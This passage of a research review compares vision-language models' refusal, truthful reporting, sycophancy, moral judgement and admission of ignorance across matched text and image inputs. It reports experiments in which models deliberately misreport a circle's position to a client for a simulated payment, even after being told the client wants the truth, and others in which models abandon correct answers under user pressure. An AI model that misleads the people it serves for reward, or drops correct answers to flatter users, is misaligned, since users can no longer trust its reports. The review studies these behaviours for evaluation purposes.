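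A random direction of the same length would be another useful control. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) includes one in a study of refusal when an image doesn't contain the answer. Steering in a random direction changed about 4 percent of 900 responses from answers to refusals and 5 percent from refusals to answers, so the overall refusal rate barely changed. An arbitrary disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the large drops in abstention that Gupta and Chakraborty found.

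### Separating how to refuse from when to refuse

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, made models refuse questions outside a chosen set of school and university subjects. Instructions alone hardly worked. On one test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused none of the questions it had been told to refuse. The researchers therefore appended a refusal such as "Sorry," to these questions and computed how the model's activations changed. They used this change as the training target for a small network that adjusts the activations.

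With this adjustment alone, the model refused 95 percent of questions outside the chosen subjects and 97 percent of those within them. Adding a gate, trained to leave activations for permitted questions unchanged, cut refusals within the chosen subjects to 0.5 percent and kept refusals outside them at 95 percent. The selectivity therefore came from the gate. The gate may have learned to recognise subjects from the typed question, so its success doesn't show that it used the image. Yang and colleagues found that steering based on text tended to suppress visual information, and they added a training term based on activations for images alone to counter this.

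This division helps explain how refusal can be partly shared between text and images and partly specific to each. The part that produces refusals seems to be largely shared, since directions and neurons found with text also affect refusal of images. The part that recognises harm seems to depend more on the form of the input. Eight of the ten models Li and colleagues tested refused an unrelated harmless question more often when shown an image of harmful printed words than when shown a harmful picture. Li and colleagues think reading the words activates the mechanism for refusing text.

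*SafeNexus* and *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* both report shared safety neurons. Their findings are compatible with this account because neither study rules out other neurons that are specific to images.

Printed words and pictures may give different results partly just because pictures are less specific. A test could compare typed requests, printed requests and pictures along the same refusal direction, measuring each relative to harmless inputs of the same form. This would show how much of the safety signal is lost when the model has to read printed words, and how much more is lost when it has to interpret a scene.

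## Truthful reporting, sycophancy and moral judgement when the evidence is an image

Besides refusal, developers try to train models to report truthfully, keep a correct answer when a user objects, weigh harms sensibly and admit when they don't know something. Few studies have tested these behaviours with matched text and images, and the best-controlled one concerns truthful reporting.

### A payment for the wrong number

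In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) had four small open models advise a client about the position of a red circle. The circle sits above a number line marked from 0 to 20, among a few other shapes. The client can't see the scene and moves to whatever whole number the model reports. In the neutral version of the prompt, the model receives its highest payment if the client ends at the circle's true position. In the biased version, it receives its highest payment if the client ends exactly three units to one side of that position. The prompt states that the payments are simulated.

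Suppose the circle is at 9 and the payment favours a report three units to the right. The truthful report is then 9, and the paid report is 12. A report of 10 or 11 goes only part of the way to 12, a report above 12 overshoots, and a report below 9 moves the client away from 12.

Each scene comes in three forms. The image form attaches the picture, the text form instead states that the circle is at 9, and the combined form does both. The rest of the prompt is the same. The combined form helps explain any difference between the other two. If the mere presence of a picture weakens the effect of the payment, the combined form should give results like the image form. If the difficulty is in reading the position from the picture, it should give results like the text form.

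Two controls test whether the model can do each part of the task. In one, a separate conversation, the model only has to say where the circle is, without any mention of payment. In the other, a plain instruction to report the position plus or minus three replaces the payment sentence, so the model has to do the same reading and arithmetic. Hasani Balyani also asked for the position with no picture and with pictures of the wrong scene. The two Qwen2.5-VL models never guessed the position without a picture, and with the wrong picture they always reported the position it showed, so their answers came from the image.

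### Fewer paid reports with images

In a pilot with 100 scenes, Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the paid report in all 100 text versions but only 68 of the image versions. In one scene, the circle was at 9 and the paid report was 12, and the model reported 12 in both versions. In another, the circle was at 12 and the paid report was 9, and the model reported 9 with text but 12, the true position, with the image. In a third, the circle was at 4 and the paid report was 7, and the model reported 7 with text but 17 with the image.

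The pilot's planned measure, the average shift towards the paid side, was 3.00 units with text and 2.70 with images, a difference small enough to be chance. The average did not show the effect because overshoots offset reports that stayed at the truth. For example, four reports that shift by 3, 3, 0 and 6 units average 3, the same as four exact paid reports. For the next study, Hasani Balyani therefore counted exact paid reports, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before running any of the 120 new scenes. The table shows the number of scenes out of 120. The InternVL3 figures come from a later study with the same scenes and prompt.

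| Model | Position read correctly | Paid report, text | Paid report, image | Paid report, combined | Plain instruction followed, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 120 | 120 | 87 | 120 | 120 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 120 | 120 | 115 | 120 | 120 |
| InternVL3 2B | 82 | 120 | 28 | 120 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75 | 19 | 6 | 21 | 19 |

Qwen2.5-VL 3B gives the clearest result. It read every position correctly and could add or subtract three from what it read, yet in 33 scenes it gave the paid report with text but not with the image, and in no scene did it do the reverse. If the form made no difference, the chance of such a one-sided split would be 2 × (1/2)³³, or about 2 in 10 billion. When the prompt stated the position and the picture was still attached, the number of paid reports returned to 120. So the gap arises when the model has to take the position from the picture, not just because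 a picture is present.

The gap was about the same when the model sampled its output at random as when it always gave its most probable answer. It also appeared with payments for reports that were off by two or four units, though it was smaller at four.

### Why this isn't greater honesty

With images, Qwen2.5-VL 3B still gave the client a false number in 100 of the 120 scenes, so fewer paid reports don't mean that images made it more honest. Of the 33 reports that didn't give the paid number, 20 gave the true position, 9 overshot the paid number, 3 went the wrong way and 1 stopped short. Some of the false numbers were worse for the client than the paid report would have been. The average shift was again close to that for text (2.74 against 3.00 units), so the nine overshoots must have averaged more than 7 units from the truth.

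The truthful reports don't seem to come from a preference for truth either. The payment favoured the left in half the scenes and the right in the other half, but 18 of the 20 truthful reports came when it favoured the left. A preference for truth should produce truthful reports about equally often in both halves.

The paid reports are also ambiguous. The prompt never tells the model to report the true position, so a model that falsely reports 12 may only be treating the payment sentence as an instruction to add three. Hasani Balyani therefore makes no claim about the models' intentions, and addressed part of the ambiguity in a later study by telling the models what the client wants.

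### Where misreading confounds the other models

Qwen2.5-VL 7B missed the paid report on only five images, each time by going the wrong way. Five images are too few to establish a difference, because the probability that all five would go in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

InternVL3 2B had a much larger gap, but it also misread about a third of the scenes. Even when told plainly to shift the position by three, it succeeded on only 44 images, so most of its difficulty has nothing to do with payment. Misreading can't explain all of it, though. Under the payment prompt, InternVL3 reported the true position on 38 images, all of them scenes where the payment favoured the right. A model that misread the position would seldom give the true number by accident, so in most of these scenes it probably read the position correctly and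 failed to add three.

Even with text, Gemma 3 4B gave the paid report in only 19 scenes. It overshot in 44, went the wrong way in 47, stopped short in 10 and never reported the truth. It could do the arithmetic, since it followed the plain instruction in all 30 text scenes that tested this. The drop from 19 paid reports with text to 6 with images is weak evidence about the effect of the input's form, because the model responds erratically to payments and misreads many pictures.

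Hasani Balyani also made 60 harder scenes, with a number on only every fifth mark and more confusing shapes. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the paid report in 55 of these with text and 10 with images, and the 7B model gave it in all 60 with text and 19 with images. The gap remained large in scenes that the models had read correctly in the separate reading test. Of the 37 scenes the 3B model had read correctly, it gave the paid report in 35 with text and 8 with images. The 7B model had read 42 correctly, and gave the paid report in all 42 with text and 17 with images.

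But a model that answers correctly in the reading test may still misread the scene when it writes its report. The hard scenes came in 30 pairs, and the scenes in each pair differed only in the circle's position. The 3B model's answers moved in the right direction in all 30 pairs in the reading test, but in only 20 when it wrote reports to the client and the payment rewarded accuracy. Some of its gap on hard scenes is therefore due to misreading that the reading test didn't detect. The 7B model did equally well in both settings (29 of 30 pairs), so its gap on hard scenes is better evidence that it failed to take the payment into account.

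### Changing the order, the goal and the client's wishes

A third study used the same 120 ordinary scenes to test what the gap depends on. In two versions, the model had to write both the circle's position and its report, in a fixed order. Another version replaced the payment with an unpaid goal that the client should end three units to one side of the circle. The last kept the payment but added that the client wants to end at the true position. Each cell shows how many reports matched the paid number or the goal, first with text and then with images.

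| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | 120 / 87 | 120 / 115 | 120 / 28 | 19 / 6 |
| Position written first | 120 / 117 | 120 / 120 | 120 / 84 | 36 / 16 |
| Report written first | 96 / 55 | 120 / 119 | 120 / 15 | 22 / 4 |
| Unpaid goal | 120 / 120 | 120 / 120 | 120 / 20 | 120 / 37 |
| Payment, client wants the truth | 120 / 116 | 120 / 120 | 120 / 12 | 24 / 5 |

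Writing the position before the report nearly closed the gap for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The gap stayed wide when the model wrote its report first, even though it then stated the position correctly for 118 of the 120 images. Asking for the position therefore helps only if the model writes it before the report. Similarly, some models recall facts about a landmark better after writing its name.

InternVL3 gave the paid report in all 84 scenes where it wrote the correct position first, and in none of the other 36. Hasani Balyani concludes that InternVL3's gap between image and text follows its reading errors. That holds when the model writes the position first, but its earlier truthful reports suggest it also has trouble adding three to a position it hasn't written down. Gemma still had a gap when it wrote the position first. In the 53 image scenes where that position was correct, it gave the paid report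 13 times, compared with 24 times with text.

The unpaid goal removed the gap for Qwen2.5-VL 3B as well, so the model doesn't have a general difficulty with reading a position and adding three in one step. But the goal also changes what counts as a good report. If the client should end at 12 and moves to the position in the model's report, 12 is the right answer and misleads nobody. The improvement could come from removing either the payment or the conflict of interest.

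Stating the client's wish makes the conflict explicit, which partly separates these explanations. With the wish stated, the 3B model's paid reports on images rose from 87 to 116. They should have fallen if conflict or an inclination towards honesty had been holding the model back. The added sentence also repeats the circle's true coordinate, which may have helped the model compute the paid number. A neutral sentence that repeats the coordinate would test this.

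When the scenes were given as text, both Qwen models and InternVL3 gave the paid report in every scene, even after reading that the client wanted the truth. This is the clearest misreporting in the four studies, and it was nearly as common with images for the two models that read every scene.

Gemma reacted differently to the client's wish. With text, it now reported the truth in 96 scenes, compared with none under the payment alone. With images, it did so in only 46. But it misread many of the images, and even when both the payment and the client favoured the truth, it gave the correct position for only 61. If 61 is roughly the number of images it could read, it was truthful in about 75 percent of those, close to the 80 percent with text. Apart from the reading errors, the wish seems to have worked about as well with images as with text.

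### Rewording the payment

The gap in Qwen2.5-VL 3B could have depended on one particular sentence, so the fourth study tried five new versions of that sentence. The gap averaged 29 percentage points and was statistically significant in four of the five. But the number of paid reports varied across versions, from 7 to 120 out of 120 with text and from 3 to 105 with images.

Hasani Balyani doesn't explain the variation, but it may reflect whether the wording spells out the sum. Two of the five wordings do, with an instruction to aim for the true coordinate plus or minus three. With these, the model gave the paid report in all 120 text scenes and in 105 and 104 image scenes. The other three include only the instruction that the client should end three units to the left or right. With these, the model gave the paid report in 7, 68 and 101 text scenes and in 3, 7 and 25 image scenes. Much of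 what looks like a response to incentives may depend on how easily this small model can turn the sentence into a calculation. Confirming this would require more wordings of each kind.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the report that the payment favoured every time, with every wording and in both image and text, when the number line ran in its usual direction. The results changed when the line ran backwards, from 20 on the left to 0 on the right. The model read all 60 of these scenes correctly. Excluding eight scenes whose text reports were off the scale, it gave the favoured report for 31 of 52 images, compared with 51 of the same 52 scenes in text. It reported the truth in 28 of the 30 images where the payment favoured a larger number and in none where it favoured a smaller one. The larger model can therefore show the same kind of gap between image and text as the smaller one when the layout is less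 familiar.

### What the payment experiments leave open

The four models have between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and most other models tried failed the entry test because they couldn't read the number line. Qwen3-VL 4B failed because it kept reasoning past its output limit, so the results don't cover models that reason at length. Such models might write down the position unprompted and show no gap. The scenes are simple computer drawings of one task, whereas a deployed sales assistant or safety monitor would receive much more varied images, and its answers would have real consequences.

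Hasani Balyani examined only the models' outputs, so the experiments with order and added text show that prompts affect the gap but don't locate its cause inside the model. The position might reach the last token too late for the model to add three to it, or it might arrive in a form that the later layers can't combine with the payment sentence. Copying activations from the text run into the image run, layer by layer, could help distinguish these possibilities.

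The results still matter for testing. Testers who gave these models the position as text would predict paid misreports in nearly every scene for three of the four, but with images they would find a mixture of paid misreports, true reports and errors.

### Giving in to a user's opinion

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) compared sycophancy across images and text, using yes-or-no questions from MME, a benchmark of image understanding. The questions were about the presence, number, position or colour of objects. For the text version, they replaced the picture with a description that contained the answer, such as one of a boy in a blue shirt.

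The model answered each question once without a user's opinion and six times with one. In four of those six versions, the user hesitantly supported or doubted a right or wrong answer. In the other two, the conversation already contained an answer, and the user said it was wrong. The flip rate is the percentage of answers given with an opinion that differed from the model's answer without one.

| Model | Flip rate, image | Flip rate, text |
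|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| InternVL2-76B | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 7.5 |

Every model changed its answer more often with images. But the flip rate counts any change, including a wrong answer that the model corrects after a helpful hint. Before seeing any opinion, InternVL2-76B scored 683 out of 800 with images and 795 with text, so it had many more mistakes to correct with images.

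The scores for each kind of opinion are more informative, because they show that the gap between images and text depends on the kind of pressure as well as the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, InternVL2-76B's score fell from 683 to 440 with images but stayed at 795 with text, so it was more sycophantic about images. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it started with similar scores in both forms (677 and 690). After the user rejected a correct answer, it scored 513 with images and 750 with text, but a hesitant wrong suggestion didn't lower its image score. InternVL2-8B showed the opposite gap when the user rejected a correct answer, scoring 313 with images and 128 with text.

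Pi and colleagues think models give in more easily on images because they have trained less on images than on text and are less confident about them. Reducing image resolution to a sixteenth raised the flip rates of three models by between 1.4 and 3.7 points, which fits this explanation. But it also lowered accuracy in two of the three, leaving more mistakes to correct, and the researchers didn't measure confidence directly. They also found that adding an opinion reduced attention to visual tokens somewhat more than attention to text. At layer 10, attention to the visual tokens fell to 59 percent of its earlier level and attention to the text fell to 66 percent, but this is only a correlation.

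If low confidence is the cause, some of the extra sycophancy may be reasonable. A model that reads that a shirt is blue has no reason to doubt the color, but a model looking at a small or shadowed shirt has some reason to listen to the user. Comparing only questions that a model answers with equal confidence from text and from images would show how much of the gap remains.

Having the model describe the image before answering didn't reliably help. When Pi and colleagues prompted Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the image and consider the user's opinion before its final answer, the rate at which it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one rose from 13.0 to 35.1 percent. After training on 30,000 examples of this procedure, the rate fell to 3.5 percent. Ordinary training on correct answers lowered it further, to 0.6 percent, but also made the model ignore most valid corrections. The training results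 therefore don't show that describing the image made the model keep its correct answers.

### Moral dilemmas as text, captions and pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models moral dilemmas in three forms. The text form is a short description. The image form is a scene in the style of a computer game, with the dilemma printed in the picture. In the caption form, the model first describes the scene and transcribes the printed words, then decides from its own text. All six models transcribed the words with over 95 percent similarity to the original.

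In one experiment, models had to decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, with ratios ranging from ten people sacrificed for each one saved to ten saved for each one sacrificed. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose the sacrifice about 10 percent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 percent at the best. With images, it did so between 30 and 35 percent of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA-1.6-34B chose the sacrifice about 10 percent of the time with text and nearly always with images, even when it meant sacrificing ten people to save one.

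For most models, decisions based on captions were close to those based on text. Since the models wrote the captions themselves, misreading the pictures can't explain much of the change between text and images. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B could solve some printed arithmetic problems from its own transcript but not from the image.

Another experiment held the numbers equal and used a regression to measure how other features affected the decision to act. The effects are in log odds, so an effect of x multiplies the odds of acting by eˣ, and 0 means no effect.

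| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, harming someone as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, harming someone as a means | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, acting benefits the model's character | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B was less willing to act when one person's death or injury was the means of saving others, and its odds of acting fell by about a third (e^−0.42 ≈ 0.66). This reluctance disappeared with images. A benefit to the decision-maker lowered LLaVA's odds of acting by 16 percent with text but raised them by 58 percent with images. The results with captions lie between those for text and images, so the extra detail in the scene accounts for some of the change.

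The models' preferences between groups also weakened. With text, the models strongly preferred saving humans to animals (about 0.9 on the researchers' scale) and favoured the young over the old and civilians over criminals. With images, the preference for humans fell below 0.5 and most of the others came close to zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as a breakdown of the models' values, but many people wouldn't want a model to have some of these preferences, such as saving women before men.

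A model that fails to read the numbers, or gives a default answer, will also produce flat curves and vanishing preferences, so these patterns don't necessarily show different moral values. LLaVA's decision to act in nearly every image scene looks like such a default. The sign changes in the table are harder to explain this way, because such answers should move an effect towards zero, not past it. LLaVA's positive effect (+0.46) is the strongest of the three, and those for GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.2-90B are small.

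A third experiment, on the trolley problem, led Yang and colleagues to a conclusion that conflicts with the vanishing preferences. The characters' features accounted for 58 percent of the influences on Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions with captions and 95 percent with images, which they interpret as stronger demographic bias. But these are shares of a total, and the share due to the number of lives fell from about 22 percent to less than 5. When one influence shrinks, the shares of the others rise even if their effects haven't grown. Comparing the absolute effects would show whether images strengthen the bias.

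Yang and colleagues hypothesize that images lead models to something like people's fast, intuitive thinking, and text to slower deliberation, but their experiments measure only decisions. A simpler possibility is that the models write less reasoning for images, as some do when arithmetic is printed in an image. Comparing the lengths of the models' responses and then asking for full reasoning in all three forms would test that.

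Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across formats than the 8B version, and Gemini-2.5-flash stayed fairly consistent in several experiments. But Gemini often refused to answer the dilemmas when they were presented as text or captions, and almost never refused when they were presented as images. If the analysis excludes refusals, its text and image results cover different sets of dilemmas, which makes its consistency hard to interpret.

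### Admitting ignorance

A model that doesn't know an answer should say so. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure factual accuracy, but it also provides evidence on whether models do this when the same question is asked with an image and in text. It has 500 questions, each in both versions. One shows a picture of a toy train and asks when the animated series about it first appeared, while the text version names the train as Thomas. A language model sorted the responses of 15 models into correct answers, incorrect answers and statements that the model couldn't answer, and agreed with human judgement on 94 of 100 responses checked.

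Nine of the models gave "can't answer" responses more often with images, and six gave them less often. These rates are hard to compare directly because the models also got more questions wrong with images, so there were more occasions for such a response. A fairer measure is the share of all failures in which the model responded that it couldn't answer. The last two columns of the table give this share, calculated from the published percentages.

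| Model | Couldn't answer, text | Couldn't answer, image | Share of failures, text | Share of failures, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 12.6 | 34 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1 | 14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.0 | 13.8 | 52 | 23 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 6.6 | 3.4 | 17 | 5 |
| QVQ-72B | 44.8 | 0.2 | 78 | under 1 |

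By this measure, seven of the 15 models admitted ignorance more readily with images and eight less readily, so images have no consistent effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet admitted ignorance more often with images only because it failed more often. Individual models can still differ a great deal between text and images. Llama-3.2-11B admitted ignorance in about half its failures with text but in less than a quarter with images. The most extreme case is QVQ-72B, a reasoning model built for visual problems. It declined to answer text questions so often that Wang and colleagues left it out of one of their comparisons.

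"I can't answer" may also mean different things in the two versions, because a model shown an image may know the fact but not recognise the train, while a model given text lacks the fact itself. A model that admits it can't identify a picture may still invent a date once it has the name. This could explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash admitted ignorance only, or almost only, with images.

A model can be more overconfident when it gets text instead of an image. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave LLaVA questions with either an image or a written description of it. Accuracy fell from 88.3 percent with the images to 72.3 percent with the descriptions, and the model became severely overconfident. The descriptions may have left out details that the questions needed. Generating a new picture from the description couldn't restore those details, but it partly corrected the overconfidence.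 Some of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from the absence of an image, perhaps because LLaVA's training on such questions nearly always included one.

Other research on abstention doesn't use matched pairs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) found that three frontier models rarely abstained under ordinary prompts. They abstained when the image or text evidence was missing, but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. The study varied which evidence was available, so it can't show whether models abstain more often when the same fact is missing from text than when it is missing from an image. Experiments that changed abstention through a model's activations have the same limitation, because their questions about photographs had no text version.

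No matched study seems to have tested whether models admit ignorance as often when a question is printed in an image as when it is given as text. Researchers could print unanswerable questions as images, keep those that a model transcribes perfectly, and count how often it admits ignorance in each format. Unlike the pictures in *VisualSimpleQA*, these images would not require the model to recognise anything beyond the words. There also appear to be no matched studies of sycophancy or moral judgement that intervene on a model's activations, so it remains unknown whether either depends on the same internal processes as refusal.
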